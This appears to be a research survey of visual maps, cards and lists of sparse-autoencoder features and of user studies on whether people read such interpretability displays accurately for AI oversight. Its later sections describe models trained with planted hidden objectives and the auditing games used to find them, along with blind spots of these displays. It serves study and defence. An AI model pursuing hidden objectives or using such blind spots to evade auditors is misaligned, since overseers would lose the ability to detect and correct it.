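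Once an overseer has such a group, plotting the activations themselves gives the clearest picture. For days and colours, Bhalla and colleagues projected the activations onto the space spanned by three of each concept's features. This reproduced the original shape more faithfully than using the strengths of those features as coordinates.

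## Displays of model features now in use

Most of the maps researchers have published for others to explore show features, one dot each, rather than activations. A viewer can browse what a model has learned about immunology or punctuation, but can't easily see the ring formed by the days of the week or the curve formed by character counts, because an SAE splits each shape into features that appear as separate dots.

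These tools and their documentation can show what a dot stands for, what determines its position and what the makers say the layout means, but not how accurately people read the display. A tool's popularity doesn't show this either, because people often like displays on which they perform badly.

### Anthropic's maps

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues released three displays of the features in their small model. One gives every feature a page with passages that activate it and the next tokens it makes more or less likely. Another shows all the features active on each token of 25 texts. The third is a flat map of the features made with UMAP.

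A feature's direction determines where its dot goes on this map. Bricken and colleagues report that similar features have small angles between their directions, and suggest that this is because such features lead the model to make similar predictions. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all lead the model to predict a space and a capital letter, so they should affect the neurons in similar ways.

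Two features can be similar by one measure but not by another. Bricken and colleagues matched features from two separately trained models by how closely their activity agreed across many texts and by which next tokens they favoured. One pair, which responded to an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, had a correlation of 0.98 on the first measure and a negative correlation on the second. Most of the disagreement probably came from tokens that neither model would have predicted. Still, two features could be close together on a map based on one measure and far apart on a map based on the other. *Interactive SAE Feature Explorer*, a small public tool, offers two kinds of UMAP layout, one based on when features are active and one on their dictionary vectors.

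In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. They published maps of the neighbourhoods around a few features and an interactive UMAP for exploring others.

Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between feature vectors. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and the one for the Isle of Skye was farther still. They conclude that distance "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space".

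That conclusion is about distances between the original vectors, but a viewer could easily apply it to distances on the screen. Templeton and colleagues read the screen this way when they describe the neighbourhood of an immunology feature. They follow gradual changes of subject down and across the picture and point out a cluster about legal and social immunity, "quite separated from the rest". The labels make the grouping believable, but if UMAP produced the layout, the width of the gap means little.

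The number of dots for a subject also depends on the size of the dictionary. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Some subjects had no dots even in the largest SAE. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They note that a model can represent a concept through a combination of broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. So an overseer who finds no dot for a dangerous subject can't conclude that the model contains no information about it.

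Anthropic told the public that the features gave "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states. The research paper cautions that a feature for lying, shown as a dot, may indicate only that the model represents the concept of lying, not that it lies.

### Goodfire's map of Llama

In 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire presented an interactive UMAP map in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*. Each dot is a feature that Goodfire's customers could use to steer the model or classify text. The company deprecated the accompanying demo and programming interface in February 2026.

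Goodfire noticed that features for formatting tokens and repeated pieces of chat data tended to lie apart from the main mass of dots, and suggested two explanations. Formatting tokens often produce very long activation vectors, so their features might also have long vectors that are far from the others. Alternatively, the model and the SAE may have memorised this text because it occurs so often.

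The first explanation works only if the map used straight-line distance between vectors of different lengths, and Goodfire doesn't say which vectors or distance it used. Angles don't depend on length, and if every vector has length 1, the choice of distance hardly matters, because

squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. UMAP could also have exaggerated the gaps. The post doesn't warn readers about this, although it does say that the company had not checked whether features with finely distinguished labels really have different effects.

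For an overseer, features missing from the map are a bigger problem than misplaced ones. Goodfire removed features it considered harmful, most of which related to graphic descriptions of crime. Together with inactive features, these made up about 3.5% of the dictionary for this model and 30% for a smaller one. The map was meant to show the features available to customers, so it presumably left out the harmful ones. Safety researchers could ask for the full set, but anyone who relied on the public map would have missed some of the features most relevant to safety.

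### Maps of vectors and maps of labels

Most tools use a language model to write a short description of each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly. A designer can then place the features on a map by their vectors or by their descriptions. The second method uses another model to turn each description into a vector, and puts features with similar descriptions close together. The two kinds of map can look much the same, but only the first uses the features' geometry.

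Some published maps don't make clear whether the features' labels or their vectors determined the layout. Hussein and colleagues labelled their Gemma features, drew them with UMAP and coloured them by cluster, but they don't say which they used to position the features. They conclude from the map that many of the features concern programming, which depends on the number of dots rather than their positions. But if the labels determined the positions, the clusters are not evidence that the model groups its features in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoder*, a documentation page on the popular interpretability website Neuronpedia, also shows a UMAP of features without explaining what the distances represent.

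Concept Explorer maps features by their text descriptions. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) say in the abstract of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* that it organises "SAE feature embeddings", but the tool takes only descriptions, example passages and identification numbers as input. They tried it on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT-5 mini wrote each description from 16 passages, and a text-embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors.

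A map of so many dots would be cluttered, so the tool uses HUMAP, a version of UMAP with several levels of detail:

1. It links each description to its nearest neighbours.
2. It simulates random walks along the links and keeps the most visited points as landmarks.
3. It maps the landmarks alone.
4. When the user selects a landmark, it maps the features around it.

In one example, a landmark expanded into 20 features for symbols and markers, including a group of "placeholder markers". This group shows the risk of mapping labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler put double angle brackets around the token that had activated a feature, to show it to GPT-5 mini. Several of GPT-5 mini's descriptions include the brackets as if they were part of the original text. One feature supposedly responds to commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and the paper gives the brackets as an example of the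 placeholder markers. At least part of the group therefore probably reflects how the researchers marked the passages rather than anything in SmolLM2.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler also suggest looking for rare concepts among isolated dots and among landmarks with few features around them. But an isolated dot represents a feature with an unusual description, and that feature may still be active often. An overseer looking for behaviour that appears in only a few inputs would do better to sort the features by how often they are active.

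One theoretical advantage of maps of labels is that they don't depend on the model's internal coordinates. If an engineer changes those coordinates and adjusts the SAE to match, each feature will still respond to the same passages, so it can keep its description and its place on the map. Such a change could alter the angles on Bricken and colleagues' map of MLP features, though the angles between Templeton and colleagues' residual-stream features are mostly protected from it.

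Making a vector map also requires choosing a distance measure, sometimes without a strong reason. *HDBSCAN is surprisingly effective*, a post about clustering SAE features, adopts cosine similarity on intuition because no clear theory describes the space of features. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, uses UMAP on normalised feature vectors and calls the map's role "primarily exploratory and qualitative". It also proposes comparing maps from models trained on different data, which is riskier because two separate UMAP maps can differ even when the features don't.

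### Curated concepts and a graph

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which the user supplies a list of concepts, such as animals and foods. The software selects features whose descriptions resemble those concepts, then uses the features' vectors to lay them out. The paper's example covers about 65,000 features in each of the 26 layers of a Gemma model.

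Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the selection depends heavily on the quality of the descriptions. When they searched for "fox", they consistently got features related to Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. A feature with a poor description might not appear, even if its vector is close to the others.

The tool shows a UMAP plot beside a graph made by a method called ball mapper. Suppose four feature vectors lie in one plane at angles of 0, 20, 40 and 100 degrees, and the user chooses a radius of 25 degrees. The software could cover them with three balls, centred at 0, 40 and 100 degrees. The graph joins the first two balls with a line because both contain the vector at 20 degrees, and leaves the third unconnected because it shares no vectors with the others.

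This graph method keeps some relationships that UMAP loses. Yan and colleagues warn that UMAP produces false and missing neighbours. In their example of three features for music albums, two were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted their closeness. The graph put all three in one node. In another case, a node containing sugar, honey and bee features marked a boundary between food and animals. When the user clicks a dot in the UMAP, the tool highlights its three nearest features, so the user can check the map directly.

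The graph also depends on the radius of the balls, which is adjustable. The four vectors in the example would form four unconnected nodes at a radius of 15 degrees and would all be connected at 65 degrees. By default, the software shrinks the balls until none contains more than five features. Yan and colleagues report that the graph shows several small clusters in the middle layers where the UMAP shows two large ones, but the limit of five may explain part of this. The graph's reliable information is in the nodes' contents and the lines between them. The nodes' positions are no more reliable than those of the dots, because one layout places each node at the average UMAP position of its features and the other arranges the nodes for clarity.

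| Map | What determines a dot's position | Task it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Feature vectors | Comparing dictionaries; finding unexpected groups |
| Templeton and colleagues | Feature vectors | Finding unexpected groups |
| Goodfire | Not stated | Finding a feature by subject |
| Hussein and colleagues | Not stated | Finding a feature by subject |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | Descriptions | Finding a feature by subject |
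| Yan and colleagues | Feature vectors, after selection by description | Finding unexpected links between chosen concepts |

None of these maps is suited to understanding the shape of a single representation. They are all flat, so viewers don't have to judge depth, and any depth cues, such as overlapping dots, are accidental. In Concept Explorer, for example, landmarks with more features around them have larger circles, which could look nearer. Simulated 3D maps of SAE features seem to be rare or absent among public tools. 3D plots are more useful in research on single representations, such as Gurnee and colleagues' curve for counting characters. In the feature maps that people can open today, errors from dimension reduction and misleading labels therefore matter much more than errors in depth perception.

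### Cards, tables and attribution graphs

An overseer who wants to check a known feature can skip the map and open the feature's card, a page of information about it. *Announcing Neuronpedia* explains that the website's cards are based on Anthropic's. Neuronpedia's card for one feature in Llama 3.1 8B has the automatic description "references to maps and their associated visual or interactive elements" and shows that the feature makes the token "Map" more likely and "Geometry" less likely. The card also lists similar features, ranked by cosine similarity. Such a list avoids UMAP's errors because it doesn't have to place the features in two dimensions.

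Users can find a feature's card by searching descriptions or by entering text to see which features activate. Neuronpedia's page for one GPT-2 dictionary offers both, along with a search by token. These searches suit an overseer who has a particular concept or prompt in mind.

Templeton and colleagues draw the passages on a card from the 20 inputs that activate the feature most strongly, and highlight each token in a deeper orange the more strongly the feature responds to it. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature responds most strongly to the bridge but also responds weakly to other landmarks, so the top examples alone make it look more specific than it is. *Announcing Neuronpedia* warns that such examples can mislead, and Neuronpedia lets users test a feature on their own text.

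Cards can also show distinctions that a map would not. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third was puzzling until the researchers decoded its strongest examples and found ordinary text. On a map, the three features might be close together with nearly identical labels, and their positions would not explain the difference.

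A sortable table can help an overseer find unexpected problems if they know what symptom to look for. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built one for models that sort text into categories. Their example is a news classifier whose SAE has 6,144 features. A user can rank these by, for instance, how often the articles that activate each feature were science or technology stories that the model misclassified as business news. The user can then open a feature near the top and read the highlighted passages.

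In a pilot test with five PhD students, some wanted to see groups of related features as well as single ones. Several of them were asking which features are active together, which a map based on the angles between feature vectors doesn't necessarily show.

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce an answer to one prompt. Lines join the features active on that prompt and represent how much each feature contributes to later ones. The viewer follows the lines and doesn't need to interpret the distance between two features. The graph can confirm that a known feature is active on the prompt, but it doesn't show everything the model represents.

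*Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's description of the method, warns that the graph comes from a replacement model, which imitates the original and is easier to interpret but may use different mechanisms. The researchers therefore alter features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. An overseer shouldn't treat a clear path through the graph as an explanation until someone has made this check.

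### An atlas made of lists

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) uses "atlas" to mean a dictionary of features that several models share, rather than a map. The atlas is mainly meant to help auditors compare a new model with familiar ones.

Wu and Che trained each atlas on four open models at once. Each atlas has 65,536 features, and each feature has one identification number and a separate vector for every model. To add a new model, they keep the features fixed and calculate only that model's vectors. An auditor can then compare how strongly different models use the same feature without aligning two maps. A second dictionary covers whatever the atlas fails to reconstruct in the new model. The auditor sees ranked lists, example prompts and automatic descriptions, which Wu and Che treat as hypotheses to test.

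The method was tested on versions of two models, Mistral and Qwen, that had been trained to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or defending Ptolemy's astronomy. In all six runs, a feature matching the hidden objective ranked first in the second dictionary. For Mistral, the best match ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a dictionary shared by two models. Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions in the second dictionary stopped the planted behaviour completely, and the behaviour remained absent on unrelated control prompts.

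The lists worked well here, but their advantage over the older methods may be small in practice, since an auditor who read the first dozen entries would have found a match with any of the methods. The test was also easier than many real audits. Wu and Che ranked the features by comparing answers that showed the hidden objective with answers that didn't, so they already knew which prompts would bring it out. They acknowledge that the method can't flag a fault common to all the reference models, because such a fault would look normal.

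### What auditors open

Public tools are only indirect evidence of what safety teams use. *Announcing Neuronpedia* invited people to "zoom around the UMAP", but by October 2026 Neuronpedia's front page did not list a feature map among its main functions. The main functions included drawing attribution graphs, steering models, inspecting single features and searching a collection of 50 million features and other vectors. One of the newest tools translates a model's activations into text. This suggests a move away from maps, although a front page shows what a site promotes, not what its visitors use.

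Wu and Che report that auditors in recent audits for hidden objectives used behavioural tests, analysis of training data and SAE tools. They say their own method offers the same kinds of evidence: descriptions, example passages, measures of how strongly each model uses a feature, and experiments that change features. They don't mention a spatial map, but their account is brief and second-hand, and a safety team could consult a map during an audit without mentioning it in a paper.

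## Tests of people reading displays of a model's internals

One way to test whether people read a display correctly is to show it to them, ask a question about the model, and compare their answers with the truth. Yang and colleagues did this with scatterplots of activations and varied the depth cues, so their experiment is the most direct link between research on depth perception and the maps an overseer might use. Most studies of newer tools have measured other things, such as whether people liked the tool or what they learned from it.

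### Estimating accuracy from a hidden layer

Thirty-two people looked at t-SNE plots of a network's last hidden layer and estimated what percentage of the inputs the network had classified correctly. Each person saw plots from one of two networks. One network answered questions about short texts, with 1,000 test inputs in 6 classes, and the other classified photographs, with 5,000 test inputs in 10 classes.

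The colour of each dot showed the true class of the input. If the network is accurate, each cluster should be nearly all one colour. If 50 of 500 dots are the wrong colour for their cluster, 90% is a reasonable guess at the network's accuracy.

Participants viewed the plots both on a monitor and in a virtual-reality headset, with up to a minute for each plot. Some of the 3D plots were still, while participants could rotate and move around the others, using a keyboard at the monitor or walking while wearing the headset. The 3D plots also varied in shading and in whether they used perspective. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,320 answers.

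The table shows how much each change multiplied the average error and the average time. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| Change | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Still plot to one the viewer could move | 0.87 (0.81 to 0.94) | 1.80 (1.63 to 2.02) |
| Flat to 3D | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.28) | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.24) |
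| Monitor to headset | 0.99 (0.86 to 1.13) | 1.45 (1.28 to 1.65) |
| No perspective to perspective | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.05) | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.08) |
| Simpler to more advanced shading | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.04) | 1.01 (0.96 to 1.06) |

Motion was the only change that clearly reduced errors, which fits the theory that motion is the main cue to the shape of a cloud of dots. But the benefit was small. Typical errors were roughly 5 to 13 percentage points, and motion would reduce an error of 10 points to 8.7.

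The third dimension probably made people slightly less accurate. Multiplying the estimates gives a rough comparison of a 3D plot that the viewer can move with a still flat plot. The error would be 0.97 times as large (1.11 × 0.87), and the time would be about twice as long (1.12 × 1.80). This ignores interactions between the changes, and the uncertainty is wide, but it suggests that motion did little more than offset the accuracy lost by adding depth. Sedlmair and colleagues similarly found that flat plots are usually enough for labelled groups.

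The headset's stereo and natural movement didn't improve accuracy on average. People took longer with the headset, partly because they walked around the plot and partly because a fault occasionally made the screen flash.

### Cues that interfere with each other

The averages leave out some interactions. Better shading tended to help with still plots, especially those of the photograph network, but it didn't help when people could move the plot and may have done slight harm. Perspective made no difference on average, but in one comparison it raised the likely range of errors from 7.7–12.0 points to 8.4–13.1. It also seemed to hurt when people viewed the photograph network in the headset and could move around. These ranges overlap a great deal, so the evidence for any single interaction is weak.

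Yang and colleagues suggest several reasons why cues might interfere. People group things that look alike, but perspective gives dots of the same class different sizes. In support of this, Stenholt found that groups were easier to see when every dot was the same size on the screen. Cues can also conflict. Perspective made distant dots smaller and the shading tended to darken them, but a small, distant dot was not always darker than a near one. The most advanced shading also produced black edges that were conspicuous in the headset.

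The participants' strategies may explain why depth cues mattered so little. Twenty-one of the 32 said they looked at how much the colours mixed or overlapped, and 17 looked at how well the classes separated. Only eight mentioned the density of the dots or the distances between them. Someone can judge whether a red cluster contains blue dots without knowing how far away the dots are, as long as nothing hides the blue ones. Nine people complained about occlusion, which rotating the plot would reduce.

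Half of the participants changed strategies between sessions, so changing the display may have affected what people looked for as well as how clearly they saw it. Yang and colleagues speculate that cues have a strong effect on realistic tasks only when the cues change how people think about the data.

### How far the result applies to overseers

The software needed the true classes to colour the dots, so it could also have used them to count the network's mistakes. An overseer would have no reason to estimate this number by eye. Looking for an unexpected group would be a more useful task, but the overseer would then have no correct colours to rely on.

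The comparison between flat and 3D plots is also limited. Each participant saw only 8 flat plots out of 104, and all of them were still. The networks were small and old by current standards. The participants were mostly students and had an average age of 23. They had studied or used machine learning or data science but had no experience of auditing large language models.

Some of the wrong answers may also have come from t-SNE rather than from the participants. To test this, a program could estimate the accuracy from the plotted coordinates and colours alone. If the program made the same mistake, the map would be a likely cause.

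### What user studies of newer tools measured

ELIA, a web application for explaining language models to non-specialists, includes a simulated 3D map of activations. Eidt and Feldhus (*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, 2026) made the map by running example prompts for 120 kinds of task, such as naming a country's capital, through the language model OLMo 2. For each kind of task, they averaged the final-layer activations of five prompts. The map is a 3D PCA plot that shows where the user's prompt lies among these averages, and a second AI model writes a description of it.

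Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried the application for about an hour. They gave the PCA plot a median clarity rating of 5 out of 5, and in interviews they called it "very clear". They gave a heatmap of influential words a median rating of 3 for ease of use.

The students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the application's three pages. Novices got 95% right, those with intermediate experience 98%, and experts 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system reduced barriers for people with little experience. But nobody answered the questions without the application, and such high scores may mean that the questions were easy. The scores also cover whole pages, so they don't show whether anyone could judge distances in the 3D plot. A student could have answered from the written description alone.

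The description may repeat the map's errors. An automated check confirmed 23 of 24 statements about where prompts lay in the plot, but it compared them with the plot's own coordinates. If PCA had placed two points close together that were far apart in the original space, a description that called them close could still pass.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows SAE features on a flat map, using UMAP to arrange them by their written descriptions. When a user types in a concept, a red pin shows where those words would lie on the map. The user can then test a feature by entering text, or by strengthening the feature and seeing how the model's output changes.

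Twelve computer science students who had taken part in research on language models tested the system. They spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. They gave the map an average of 4.5 out of 5 for helping them understand how features were distributed. One student complained that relevant and irrelevant features were sometimes too close together.

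Li and colleagues don't report how many students found the right feature, and they didn't compare the system with a simple search. The ratings therefore show that the students liked the map, but not that it helped them.

Another of the system's displays plots passages by how strongly they activate a feature and how closely they match its description. Positions in the plot therefore have a clear meaning, and a passage that scores high on one measure and low on the other stands out. In one example, the plot led an expert user to an error in a label. The feature was described as responding to plants, but it also responded to "plant" meaning a factory.

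### Studies with a comparison group

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 61 non-experts that compared two teaching tools, neither of which is a spatial map of activations. The PatchLens tool shows a grid with one row for each input token and one column for each layer. Each cell contains the word that the model would favour if the activation there went straight to the output step. The user can copy an activation by dragging its cell from one prompt's grid to another's, then see whether the answer changes. The other tool, Transformer Explainer, shows how the parts of a transformer fit together.

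After using one of the tools, participants took a 13-question quiz. PatchLens users got 7.44 right on average, and Transformer Explainer users got 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer right answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the experiment doesn't show which tool taught people more. PatchLens users explored more, with 21 of 32 writing a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 Transformer Explainer users.

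This test measured learning and did not require anyone to find a fault in a model. But an earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students is relevant to oversight. Ten of them completed a tutorial on reading intermediate layers, and nine of those found something potentially interesting in prompts they wrote themselves, but they struggled to tell whether it was a general pattern. Some said they trusted the techniques because they had talked to the organisers, not because of the results.

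Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display that was meant to warn people about a chatbot's behaviour. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Before talking to it, about half of them saw a circular chart of traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The software calculated each trait from the model's activation at the end of the instructions:

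score = (a · b) / |b|

Here, a is the activation and b is a direction that separates responses with the trait from responses with its opposite. The software then rescaled the scores and drew them as wedges of different lengths. The chart shows readings of internal activations, but it isn't a map, because the distance between two wedges has no meaning.

People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. But they didn't revise their instructions more often than the other group, and their finished chatbots had similar trait scores. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They did trust their chatbots more, with an average of 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.042).

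The evidence that the chart caused this extra trust is weak. The difference in trust was the only significant one among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. The group that saw the chart also started with slightly higher trust, and the increase from the starting level did not differ significantly between the groups.

The study can't show whether the extra trust was justified. Participants predicted the chatbot's traits only before they saw the chart, and they misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that Karny and colleagues could analyse, expecting too much honesty, for example, and too little sycophancy. The researchers treated the chart's own scores as the correct answers, so the test measured agreement with the chart rather than with the chatbot's behaviour. In one promising case, a participant had asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritise it, and then received false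 information from the chatbot. A better test would count how often such warnings were right.

### Confidence without accuracy

A display can do harm if it makes overseers more confident without making them more accurate. Most of the evidence on this comes from written explanations of an AI system's answers, which are very different from maps of activations.

In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, even though their confidence had increased. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, who tested 301 people. Longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling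 right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations don't always have this effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation and found no significant difference in average confidence (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7; p = 0.652). Some explanations improve people's decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations that pointed to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

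The content of the explanation may account for some of this disagreement. A longer explanation can sound more convincing even if, unlike a pointer to specific evidence, it gives the reader nothing to check. A map with sharp clusters may be more like the longer explanation, because it looks informative but doesn't show which gaps are real. In a similar result with ordinary data, Heulot and colleagues found that people were as confident with a plain map that misled them as with a coloured one that corrected its errors.

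There is less evidence for displays of a model's internals. In the PatchLens experiment, the two groups rated their own understanding similarly (3.45 and 3.30 out of 5), although the PatchLens group got 57% of the quiz right and the other group 67%. In both groups, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research in which machine-learning practitioners trusted the outputs of interpretability tools too much and used them to support conclusions that the methods couldn't justify. Technical experience may therefore not protect an overseer from this mistake.

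### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditing game is closer to an overseer's job. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how such games can measure a tool's value by comparing auditors who have it with auditors who don't.

In a 2025 auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective, using methods that included SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find it. This shows that people with more access can succeed, but the three teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the result can't show how much the SAEs helped, and it shows even less about the value of arranging SAE features on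 a map.

Many newer games use AI agents as auditors, which makes it easier to repeat an audit with different tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool at a time before making ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of inventing citations. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. The groups differed in how the researchers had trained the behaviour into them. These figures don't measure how well a person would read a picture.

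It is also unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours would find problems that arise in ordinary training. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes one such problem. The researchers trained models to recognise peer reviews written by AI, and suspected a shortcut because the models were almost perfect. They used sparse autoencoders to list the features that most affected the models' decisions. One feature responded to double colons after bold headings, and it was active in 54,293 AI reviews but only 11 human ones.

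Dugan and colleagues found this with a ranked list rather than a map. They tested the feature descriptions by having another AI model rewrite the texts, and didn't compare people with and without the list. Still, the case shows that a simple display of internals can reveal a problem that nobody planted. Dugan and colleagues note that whether it is a problem depends on the use, because a consistent formatting habit might be a fair sign of AI writing.

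### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies asked overseers to find a real problem that a spatial display could either reveal or hide.

A suitable experiment would show auditors the same features of a model as a ranked list, a flat map, and a 3D map they could rotate. Some models would have a problem, such as a detector's reliance on formatting, that the researchers had confirmed by other means, and others would have no known problem.

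The researchers would also need three kinds of map. In the first, the problem should appear as a separate group of dots. In the second, dimension reduction should have mixed those dots with harmless ones. The third should show an isolated cluster with a harmless cause, such as unusually long activation vectors for formatting tokens. Without the second and third kinds, the experiment would test only the cases in which a map helps.

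A test should count false alarms as well as the problems auditors find, because an auditor who flags every model will find every problem. Suppose there are 20 faulty models and 20 sound ones. With a list, auditors flag 14 of the faulty models and 4 of the sound ones, so they are right about 30 of the 40. With a map, they flag 18 of the faulty models and 16 of the sound ones, so they are right about 22. The map helps auditors detect more faulty models but makes them worse at telling faulty models from sound ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

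The experiment would have to be larger than most of the studies so far. If each person audits one model, it would need about 93 people per display to have an 80% chance of a significant result when the success rate rises from 50% to 70%. Having each person audit several models would reduce that number, but each model would need a different problem, since someone who has found one formatting shortcut will look for another.
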